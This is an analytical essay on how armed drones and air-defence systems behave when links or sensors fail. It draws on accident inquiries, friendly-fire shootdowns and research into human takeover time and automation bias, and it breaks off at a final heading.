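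A Reaper accident in May 2017 followed a failed attempt to send the aircraft a new emergency mission. One crew usually flies a Reaper by satellite for most of its mission, then hands it to a second crew near the runway, which lands it by direct radio. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*, the landing crew took control at 20:03 and tried to send an emergency mission for the local area. The attempt failed, although the pilot remembered seeing the message "Emergency Mission Transmitting", which appears only briefly. The crew then switched off the satellite modem before landing, a common practice that freed the first crew for other work but prevented it from taking the aircraft back.

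At 20:25, on final approach, the landing crew stopped receiving data because another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power. The crew could still send commands but couldn't see what the aircraft was doing. A Reaper starts its emergency mission only when it stops receiving commands, so about a minute later the crew followed procedure and deliberately cut the command link. As designed, the aircraft then followed the last emergency mission it had received, which was the first crew's. That crew hadn't deleted the old waypoints, so the Reaper flew away from the airfield toward them with its transmitters off. It ran out of fuel and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the loss of data.

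A lost-link routine can also suit one phase of flight and be wrong for the next. In September 2020 a Reaper had just landed at an air base in Kuwait when another crew transmitted on the same frequency and cut its link. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*, the aircraft was rolling down the runway and had begun an uncontrolled left turn when its lost-link procedure tried to apply full power and take off again. It left the runway, and the accident cost about $42 million. Climbing away would have made sense if the aircraft had lost its link just before touchdown.

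Operators can be wrong about whether the lost-link routine is running. A U.S. Air Force inquiry into the loss of an MQ-1B Predator in March 2016 found that a software fault had frozen the pilot's console just as the aircraft lost its data link. The crew switched to a second console, which restored the link, but the half carrying data back from the aircraft failed again about five seconds later. The crew concluded that both halves were down and that the Predator was flying its emergency mission. In fact, it was still receiving commands from a console with the throttle at idle.

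These accidents are a poor guide to how often lost-link routines fail, because the military investigates crashes but not the many flights that end normally. The Register (2010) described lost links as routine events that seldom have serious consequences. But when a lost-link routine fails, the aircraft can fly a long way. In January 2017 the US Army lost track of an RQ-7 Shadow, a reconnaissance drone, during training in southern Arizona. Fortune (2017) reported that a hiker found it ten days later in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado. It had flown about 600 miles, although its normal range is 77 miles. The lower figure presumably reflects the reach of its radio link, so it doesn't limit how far the aircraft can fly after losing that link.

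### Fire Scout and the runaway Reaper

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, FlightGlobal reported. The helicopter should have returned to base, but it turned northwest and flew about 23 miles into the restricted airspace around Washington. NBC4 Washington's *Rogue Navy Aircraft Entered Restricted Air Space* quotes a Navy spokesman who said it was about 40 miles from the city. The operators then switched to another ground control station, regained the link and landed the helicopter safely.

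The Navy blamed the Fire Scout's software, and a rear admiral called the problem a "software logic flaw". The helicopter had a suitable routine but didn't follow it, so checking the planned route before take-off would not have prevented the incident. The helicopter was saved because people had a second way to reach it. This worked because the aircraft could still receive commands, which suggests that at least part of the communications fault was on the ground.

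On 13 September 2009, a U.S. Air Force crew lost control of an armed Reaper over Afghanistan, and the drone kept to a course that would have taken it out of the country. The Air Force's official announcement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, states that a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote northern area. *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, later relayed a fuller account from the New York Times, based on leaked Pentagon documents. In that account, the Reaper was heading for Tajikistan, and after repeated attempts to regain control failed, an F-15E fighter hit its engine with a Sidewinder missile. The operator then regained control at the last minute and steered the drone into a mountainside.

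Neither account explains why the Reaper didn't fly an emergency mission back to base. The incident shows how much a force may need when the onboard fallback fails. The Air Force controlled the airspace and had a fighter within reach and enough time to use it. A force operating a small drone over contested territory would probably have none of these advantages.

### Finishing an attack or searching for a target

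A munition can rarely return home when it loses contact. The important question is whether it was finishing an attack on a target that a person chose or searching for a target of its own at the time.

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, makes the case for letting weapons finish an attack without human supervision. His main example is the CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon that flies to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads over it. Each warhead picks out a vehicle by laser and infrared sensor and attacks within seconds. A person has already chosen the group, and the warheads search an area of only about 1,500 by 500 feet. Supervising them all would take 40 operators, and Work argues that requiring this could push commanders towards less accurate unguided weapons.

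Searching becomes riskier as it covers more area and takes more time. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, flew to where an enemy ship was supposed to be. If it found nothing there, it used radar to search everywhere the ship could have gone since launch. A ship travelling at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles after half an hour, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area is four times as large and may contain many other ships.

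The US military did not field a similar weapon for use on land. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could fly up to 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles, about 2,300 times the area a CBU-105 covers, and attack anything that matched its library of targets. Tests succeeded, but defence leaders judged the risk of hitting the wrong thing too high, especially in longer or wider searches. Work cites a Pentagon rule that a weapon which can't finish an attack within the intended time should either stop or request further input from a person. A data link would have allowed such requests, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something else to attack.

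Surroundings matter as well as area and time. CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979, lay in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It could wait unsupervised for a long time, but it did not attack surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

### Five current weapons

The Switchblade 600 mainly finishes attacks that a person has started. Just Security describes earlier versions as largely piloted by people, who gave up control only for the final dive. Because the munition could keep pursuing a selected target after its link failed, the operator could lose the chance to call off the attack, for instance if a civilian car pulled up beside the target. The munition could also pursue the wrong vehicle if its camera briefly lost the target and its software picked up a similar one nearby.

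The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, had somewhat more latitude. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the onboard software could identify and prioritise targets within each group, and so could affect which aircraft a drone hit. Airfields suit this approach because large military aircraft stand in the open and few civilian objects look like them.

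Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, reportedly selects targets by itself. If so, losing its link may make no difference to whether it attacks. Ukrainian military intelligence examined examples and said the drone seemed to navigate largely by comparing its camera view with stored images of the ground. Jamming would do little against that, but smoke, fog or fresh snow could affect its navigation and targeting at the same time.

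Harpy also needs no link while it searches, but it can home in on an enemy radar only while the radar is transmitting. According to published descriptions, the drone breaks off its dive and resumes its search if the radar shuts down. This is a sensible way to withhold fire when the evidence for a target disappears, but it leaves an armed weapon overhead, looking for another matching signal.

When a weapon attacks without a data link to its operator, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it acted fully autonomously. According to a 2021 UN report, the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, may have attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without such a link. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputed this and says that a person is meant to carry out the drone's strike missions. The missing link alone is consistent with either account,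 because the drone could have been finishing an attack that a person had started.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

Jamming is the main reason Ukrainian forces want drones that can finish an attack alone. A small piloted drone often loses its video just before impact, when it drops low and hills or buildings block the signal, and jammers near the target make this worse. With terminal guidance, the operator marks the target while the video still works, and onboard software steers the drone the rest of the way.

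Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that automated guidance raised the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. A unit needs about seven drones per hit at a 15% success rate, but fewer than two at 75%. A month earlier, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported that 60–80% of ordinary piloted drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operator's skill.

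That implies that 20 to 40% got through, a higher baseline than Bondar's. Against that baseline, terminal guidance would improve results roughly two to four times, rather than four times or more. The comparison is loose because reaching a target isn't quite the same as attacking it successfully. Neither set of figures comes from a controlled trial in which similar drones faced the same jamming with and without the guidance. Crews may also save their better drones for easier or more valuable targets, which would distort the comparison. The gain is probably real and large, but its exact size is uncertain.

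Hit rates also don't show whether the drone hit the right target. Terminal guidance follows whatever the operator marked, so a drone that hits a decoy can count as a success. To avoid jamming, both armies also have drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without radio and keeps the operator in control throughout the flight. The cable limits range and can snag or break.

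### Drones that stray into other countries

Long-range attack drones fly for hours and navigate mostly by satellite, with a cheap inertial unit as backup, so jamming or spoofing early in a flight can take them far off course. Because these drones are built for one-way trips, many have no return point and keep flying.

In August 2025 a drone crashed and exploded in a field in Tartu County, in southern Estonia. Estonia's security service thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone headed for a target in Russia and that Russian jamming had pushed it off course. Jamming that protects one side's territory can divert drones into a neighbouring country.

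The cause is harder to establish when a government has reasons to call an intrusion an accident. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO fighters shot some of them down. Belarus's military said jamming had sent drones off course, while the Polish government called the incursion deliberate. The number of drones doesn't prove the incursion was deliberate, because one jammer can affect many drones in the same raid. Investigators would need the routes stored in the wreckage to compare where the drones went with where they were sent.

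A drone that has gone off course may still be armed. A Russian Gerbera, a cheap drone often used as a decoy, flew into Lithuania in late July 2025 and came down on a military training ground. When soldiers found it about a week later, it was carrying roughly two kilograms of explosives.

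## What has happened when forces fired on a degraded picture?

When jamming sends a drone off course, usually no one has made a decision, but air-defence crews with faulty data have to decide whether to fire, often in about a minute. Official inquiries have examined several such decisions, including four shootdowns of friendly or civilian aircraft. In the best-known case that ended well, a Soviet officer handled a false missile alarm in 1983.

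### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18F fighters that belonged to USS Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet whose two crew members had just ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Hours earlier, the carrier's group had launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the rebel movement that holds much of Yemen, and had been fending off their missiles and drones since.

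Three of the cruiser's systems could have shown that the jets were friendly: IFF, Link 16 and a cooperative tracking system. Link 16 is a radio network over which aircraft report their own position and identity. The cooperative tracking system combines sensor data from several ships and aircraft into what DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, describes as a single composite picture. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the Navy's redacted investigation, notes that the cruiser had known problems with all three systems when it deployed. In the week before the shootdown, its log recorded an average of eleven IFF faults a day. IFF failed five more times in the last five hours, and the crew reset it each time without telling the strike group, which had standing orders that every ship's IFF must work.

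According to Air Force Times, Link 16 went down at about 18:00 GMT and came back just after 21:00, more than two hours before the cruiser fired at about 23:25. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, and the link's return may have encouraged that belief.

The radar picture had gaps too. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagement so a helicopter could land. A radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.

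The cruiser's screens showed the two jets as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Some of the crew thought that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had just taken over and didn't know that IFF was malfunctioning. A missing reply is weaker evidence of a missile when the equipment is faulty, so a crew that doesn't know about the fault will give it too much weight. Suppose a working system fails to get a reply from 2% of friendly aircraft, and a missile never replies. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that the object is a missile by 50. If the equipment misses half of all friendly replies, a missing reply only doubles those odds.

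Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three similar cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote in February 2025, ten months before the Navy released its findings. By this account, one operator did receive a valid IFF reply from the jet. The cruiser then shut down part of its radar for the helicopter, and when the radar detected the jet again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. If that is right, the ship had correctly identified the jet, then lost that identification during a gap in coverage. Eyer also writes that the missile system will not fire at a target that returns a valid IFF code. This safeguard gives no protection if the reply never reaches the software.

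The captain decided to fire in what he believed was self-defence, with two other officers directly involved in the decision. Shukla puts the detection of the two tracks at 23:23 and the first launch at 23:24. Air Force Times puts the launch a minute later, so the crew had roughly one to two minutes between detection and launch. The first jet was then at about 2,000 feet and 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The cruiser fired its second missile about 40 seconds after the first.

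Officers on the carrier could have intervened. The strike group operated by "command by negation", under which subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior overrules them. As with an operator-supervised weapon, silence counts as consent. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators concluded the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. The launches were only 40 seconds apart, so a supervisor would have had to recognise the mistake almost at once.

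The investigators blamed the captain most and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that sailors across the group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown but did not speak up forcefully enough. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* adds that crew members relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not taken part in planning the strikes. Shukla writes that its crew had only a few printed slides from the briefing, without the plan for the defending fighters.

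Accounts differ on how much the equipment faults contributed. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor training, backup and cohesion but leaves out the faults. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failure contributed. That can't be right, because the investigation, as quoted by The War Zone, cites the deficient condition of the ship's IFF, cooperative tracking and Link 16. A Navy officer also told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent over $55 million on fixing the combat system. The faults removed the jets' identity from the screen, and the crew then failed to work it out from other information.

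### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft within two weeks. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both crew members died. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* gives the time as 23:48 GMT on 22 March 2003, nearly three the next morning in Kuwait.

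The battery received no IFF reply from the Tornado. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the aircraft's IFF equipment had most likely lost power without any warning to the crew. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only through another unit and couldn't see the wider air picture.

The Patriot's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The software classified objects partly by their flight path. Its criteria were broad enough to cover many types of missile from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land also met them. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired under the rules for self-defence.

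Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed those rules and misidentified the aircraft, and that no single cause was to blame. The board criticised the failed IFF, the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, and the battery's isolation. It thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. Shukla notes that nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area. The board also found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

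On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18C, near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had wrongly classified a track as an Iraqi ballistic missile. Accounts differ on whether the track came from the jet or from interference between radars.

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units had begun to keep their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire without some human action. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes what followed in *Army of None* (2018). When the supposed missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation. But the battery was still in automatic mode, so the order unintentionally allowed the system to fire, and it did so once the launchers were ready. Nobody had ordered an engagement or had time to stop it.

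In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published the summary of a study of Patriot's performance in the war. The board blamed poor IFF performance, a lack of shared information about the airspace, and largely automatic operation. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If one sortie in 10,000 had produced a false missile track, there would have been about four false tracks alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of missile warnings would then have been wrong, even though the software handled 99.99% of friendly flights correctly.

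### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, January 2020

On 8 January 2020, Iran's air defences were on alert for retaliation, a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq. An Iranian crew operating a Tor, a vehicle-mounted short-range missile system, shot down a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board.

Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the crew had moved the vehicle that night and failed to realign it with north, which left its bearings wrong by a little over 100 degrees. The radar was working and had detected a real aircraft, but the display put it in the wrong place, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching Tehran from the southwest.

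This fault would pass many of the checks that a tracker can make on its own data. Rotating every measurement by the same angle leaves distances, speeds and the shape of each flight path unchanged, so successive echoes still closely match the filter's predictions. But an error this large should be obvious to anyone who compares an aircraft's position on the display with its known position from another source.

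The operator had no such source. By the investigators' account, he tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message didn't get through. The rules forbade him to fire without approval, but he fired anyway. By their timeline, he launched the first missile about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft. The head of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force had earlier put the interval at ten seconds. The aircraft stayed on course after the first missile, and the operator fired another about 30 seconds later.

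The information the operator needed was available elsewhere but didn't reach him. The 737 was transmitting its identity, and civilian controllers had cleared its departure with the military and were following it. The Tor could fire even without the link that the rules depended on. A rule against firing without contact works only if the operator obeys it or the equipment enforces it.

Iran's investigators blamed the misalignment, the lost message and the operator's decision, and found that the authorities had underestimated the danger to civilian flights. Their findings deserve some caution because Iran was investigating its own armed forces. A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack and that the operator had probably acted on his own. But it held Iran's senior officials responsible for leaving the airspace open and for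 failures of command, and complained that Iran had not supported its account with enough evidence.

### Petrov's false alarm, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet command centre for early-warning satellites, south of Moscow. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then reported four more. The Soviet Union never published an inquiry, so this account rests largely on interviews with Petrov and the recollections of his superior, General Yuri Votintsev.

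The satellite data was false, but Petrov's screens showed a launch warning with the highest level of reliability. He told the BBC in 2013 that a detection had to pass nearly 30 levels of checking. But those checks all used data from the same satellite system, so a false signal that passed one could pass the others.

Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine, and he could not launch anything himself. His superiors would have had little time to decide on a response, since a missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive. He reported a false alarm after roughly five minutes. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had thought the odds of the warning being genuine were about even.

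Several things counted against the warning. Petrov expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable. Colleagues who examined the satellite images couldn't see a launch. Ground radars, which used a different physical principle, showed nothing either. This was weak evidence at first, because the radars could detect a missile only after it rose above their horizon, but it became much stronger as nothing appeared over the next quarter of an hour.

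Soviet investigators traced the alarm to sunlight that happened to reflect off high clouds toward the satellite. Engineers later added a cross-check against a satellite in a different orbit, which would view the same clouds from another angle. Votintsev praised Petrov at first, but the army then reprimanded Petrov for not keeping his log during the alarm.

### What the cases have in common

The 2026 war with Iran has produced more friendly-fire losses. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, attributes the loss of three fighters on 1 March to Kuwaiti air defences but leaves the cause open. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that another American aircraft mistakenly targeted an F-16 on 4 December. Neither source establishes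 what the shooters saw on their displays, so the table omits both incidents.

| Case | Missing or false information | What the display showed | Who decided | Time available | Main causes that investigators named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unreliable IFF, Link 16 and shared tracks | Unknown aircraft, which the crew took for missiles | Ship's captain | 1–2 minutes | Captain's judgement, training, poor backup |
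| Tornado, 2003 | No IFF reply, no wider air picture | Anti-radiation missile | Patriot crew | About 1 minute | Broad criteria, rules, training, IFF |
| F/A-18C, 2003 | False missile track | Ballistic missile | Officer readied launchers; system fired | Almost none after the "ready" order | IFF, poor shared picture, heavy automation |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Wrong bearings, no contact with command | Aircraft approaching Tehran | Tor operator | About 45 seconds | Misalignment, lost message, unapproved firing |
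| Petrov, 1983 | False satellite detections | Five nuclear missiles | Petrov, who advised his superiors | About 5 minutes to report | Sunlight on clouds |

People made the decision to fire in three of the four shootdowns, so having a person in control was not enough to prevent them. Each person had the same faulty picture as the machine and at most a minute or two to question it. Experiments on people's tendency to trust automated advice also suggest that having a person in control is not enough. In the fourth shootdown, that of the F/A-18C, the person thought there was still another decision to make.

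CNA (2018), a US research organisation that studies military operations, reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of cases. It found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and that friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties in the main phase of the 2003 Iraq war. CNA argues against relying on human control of the final decision to fire. It suggests that forces did better when they did some of the critical work earlier, which left people fewer decisions to make under pressure. On Gettysburg, that earlier work would have included reporting the IFF faults and telling the new shift about them.

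Unreported faults are a recurring problem. Gettysburg's crew had seen IFF fail repeatedly and had not told the strike group. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot shootdowns for the US Army, later wrote that operational tests had revealed the system's misclassification problems before the war, but that the Army had not covered them in training. By Iran's account, however, nobody had noticed the Tor's misalignment. Petrov doubted the warning partly because he knew the system's weaknesses, which shows the benefit of passing such knowledge on.

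Petrov also had an independent source of information in front of him. In at least three of the shootdowns, someone nearby had information that could have prevented the mistake, but it reached the person deciding too late or not at all. Truman's approach controllers were talking to the jet that Gettysburg hit, other units had a wider picture than the isolated Patriot battery, and Tehran's controllers were tracking flight 752. An independent sensor is therefore of little use in preventing such mistakes unless its data arrives by a route that still works after the original failure.

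One good outcome is weak evidence for a general rule, and by Petrov's own estimate he could easily have been wrong. He also had several minutes, did not control a weapon, and did not risk having his own post destroyed within the next minute if he waited. The shooters on Gettysburg and at the Patriot batteries believed that they or the people they were protecting were about to be hit. Waiting can be fatal in that situation, as it was for members of USS Stark's crew in 1987.

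Like the lost-link accidents, these cases can't show how often things go wrong, because inquiries rarely examine crews who coped. Gettysburg tracked a third friendly jet that night and did not fire at it. To estimate the risk, researchers would need records of every time IFF failed or a link dropped, including the times the crew was correct to fire or wait.

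## When can a person take over in time, and do better than the machine?

Handing a decision to a person is useful only if the person can respond in time and has information the machine lacks or can judge something it can't. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, but little information beyond what the software showed them.

The time available depends on the weapon and the target. Suppose an air-defence battery detects a cruise missile 25 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres per second. The crew wants to hit it at least five kilometres out, and an interceptor takes about six seconds to fly that far, so it must launch within 74 seconds of detection. If the radar picture degrades at 40 seconds, a person has 34 seconds to notice the takeover request, understand the situation and decide. If the software takes ten of those seconds to confirm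 the fault before alerting anyone, 24 remain. When a ship's gun faces the same missile at two kilometres, impact is eight seconds away, which may be enough time for an alert sailor to press a stop button but not to reassess the evidence.

Extra knowledge also takes time to obtain. An operator who calls an airport controller about an unknown aircraft may get much better information than the radar provides, but get it 20 seconds too late.

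### Why monitoring makes takeover harder

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that automating a task can make the remaining human part of it harder. The paper was mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators with the rest, which usually included taking over when something unusual went wrong. But skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one. A takeover also demands more skill than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong.

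Attention fades much faster than skill. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective visual watch on something that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor it, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this problem, because people can copy down numbers without paying attention to them.

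John Hawley, who studied the Patriot shootdowns, found much the same in air defence. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that people are poor at monitoring for long stretches and then suddenly stepping in, and that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. He criticised training built around routine drills, which can teach a crew to work the console quickly without teaching them to recognise when the console is wrong.

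Experiments support the general pattern. In one published in 1995, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the system was working. The researchers thought people lost awareness partly because they had shifted from actively working out what was happening to passively receiving information about it.

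A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared more and less automated versions of the same task. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1) and worse performance when it failed and people had to resume the task by hand (−0.34). On average, more automation also went with lower awareness of the situation, but of the 11 experiments that measured this, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

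Both effects on performance were stronger in experiments that compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also choose or recommend an action. The correlations were 0.68 when the machine was working and −0.90 after it broke down. This suggests that a crew is better prepared for a failure if its display reads "unknown aircraft, descending, no IFF reply" than if it reads "engage". The evidence is limited because only six of the 18 experiments made this comparison, and 14 of the 18 used students as participants.

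### Seconds to regain a steering wheel

Research on self-driving cars has produced by far the most data on how quickly people take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies measured the time from a takeover request or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Their mean times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

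Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment than the first. In a handful of studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a request they could hear or feel than to one that appeared only on a screen.

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. The longest mean, 19.79 seconds, came from a study that gave people a 60-second countdown. So these times partly reflect how urgent people thought the situation was, and those who responded slowly may have been able to respond faster.

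Averages are also a poor basis for a safety limit. In the countdown study, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, so some drivers took far longer than 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied widely in conditions where the average was slow. In a later talk, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) cautioned that individual times could be much longer than the means, and that the analysis covered how soon people acted rather than how well.

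Newer experiments measure more than reaction time. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) relates reaction time and the quality of the takeover to drivers' awareness and spare mental capacity. Each participant took over nine times in a simulator, with different traffic and distractions. *When Context Dominates* (2026) compares takeovers for an unexpected pedestrian with takeovers for a crash ahead, while varying what else the driver is doing.

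Both driving experiments were designed in ways that probably make takeover look easier than it would be with weapons. In the 2025 experiment, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after each session began, so nobody had been watching an uneventful screen for hours. In the 2026 experiment, a voice asked the driver to take control because of an upcoming hazard, which then appeared in front of the car. A weapon that has lost sensor coverage may be able to report only that part of its picture is missing, and the operator can't look through a windscreen to see that part.

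### Minutes to rebuild an air picture

The physical part of a takeover is probably similar in a car and at a console. An operator can look up, find the right screen and put a hand on a control in a few seconds. But a driver can see most of the relevant surroundings at once and already knows what cars and pedestrians usually do. An air-defence operator has to work out which tracks are current, which are predictions, which friendly aircraft should be in the area and what has changed since the last reliable update.

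*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) directly compares monitoring on the ground and in the air. Its 18 participants, all students or research staff at Cranfield University in England, monitored either eight vehicles around a car or 14 drones at three different heights. In the aerial version, they also had to watch for hazards above and below. Participants only had to observe and report, so even the aerial task was easier than deciding whether to fire.

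The best available estimate of how long it takes to rebuild a complex picture comes from industry. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They were forming predictions and half-made decisions to use later, which takes longer than reading the current values. Someone who has to act at once can use only minimal information.

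The 15-minute figure comes from plant operators, who had the time and chose to use it. An air-defence crew already on watch may need less, because it knows much of the situation before anything fails. Such a crew might take from several seconds to several minutes to rebuild its picture, depending on how many tracks it must check and how closely it was following them. A crew that has just come on shift, as Gettysburg's had, is likely to take closer to several minutes.

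Bainbridge argued that the right response to a failure depends on how quickly it develops. If a plant can safely run on for several minutes, an operator can work out what is wrong and shut it down by hand. If it fails within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Between these extremes, operators can gain time with a few responses that they have practised until they can perform them without thinking. For example, a weapon's crew might use a single switch to stop new engagements while they check the tracks.

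Recent drone experiments give people somewhat longer than the average driver takes. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants, who did not need drone experience, watched ten short flight videos. When a critical situation arose, a sound announced the handover. The video ran for ten more seconds, and participants then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. To study how people judge moral responsibility after a bad outcome, the experiment made every action in the last flight lead to a crash, even though some looked plausible. A weapon could create the same situation by handing over so late that no good choices remain, leaving the operator responsible but without real control.

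### When people follow bad advice

A person who responds in time may still defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had ten seconds for the easier images and seven for the harder ones, with the aircraft's features partly or entirely hidden. After answering, most received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

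People changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. If half of the advice was wrong, about half of it would have contradicted their first answer, so they would have switched in nearly half of the disagreements. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice, though this willingness seems to drop among those who know a lot. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate of switching was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those with a moderate background, and 16% among those who knew most.

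But switching is not necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a system described as thoroughly tested. Whether people followed the right advice is more informative than whether they switched. Among those who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

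Skill at the task helped too. People who had correctly identified all five practice aircraft followed a well-tested AI about 20% of the time and one still in testing 16% of the time. Those who had identified none correctly switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, with little difference between the two AIs.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a reasonable stand-in for military personnel, because fairly junior people do this kind of identification. That seems doubtful for trained crews, who know their equipment and may die if they wait too long. Danger could make a crew check more carefully or accept the first answer on the screen, and a survey can't show which.

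*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) recorded brain activity while people worked with drones in virtual reality and an AI sometimes gave them deceptive advice. Around the moment they pressed the button, a signal over the front of the brain was strong when people resisted the advice and much weaker when they followed it. Activity at the back of the brain, which handles vision, still contained information about the true answer. The paper concludes that people who followed the AI failed to register a conflict, rather than weighing the evidence and getting it wrong. Averaged brain signals can't establish that on their own, since tiredness or inattention might produce a similar difference. But if the conclusion is right, showing operators good evidence won't be enough unless something also prompts them to compare it with the advice.

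People can also check the computer too much. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because operators still made every decision themselves and checking it added to their work.

### How long should the machine wait?

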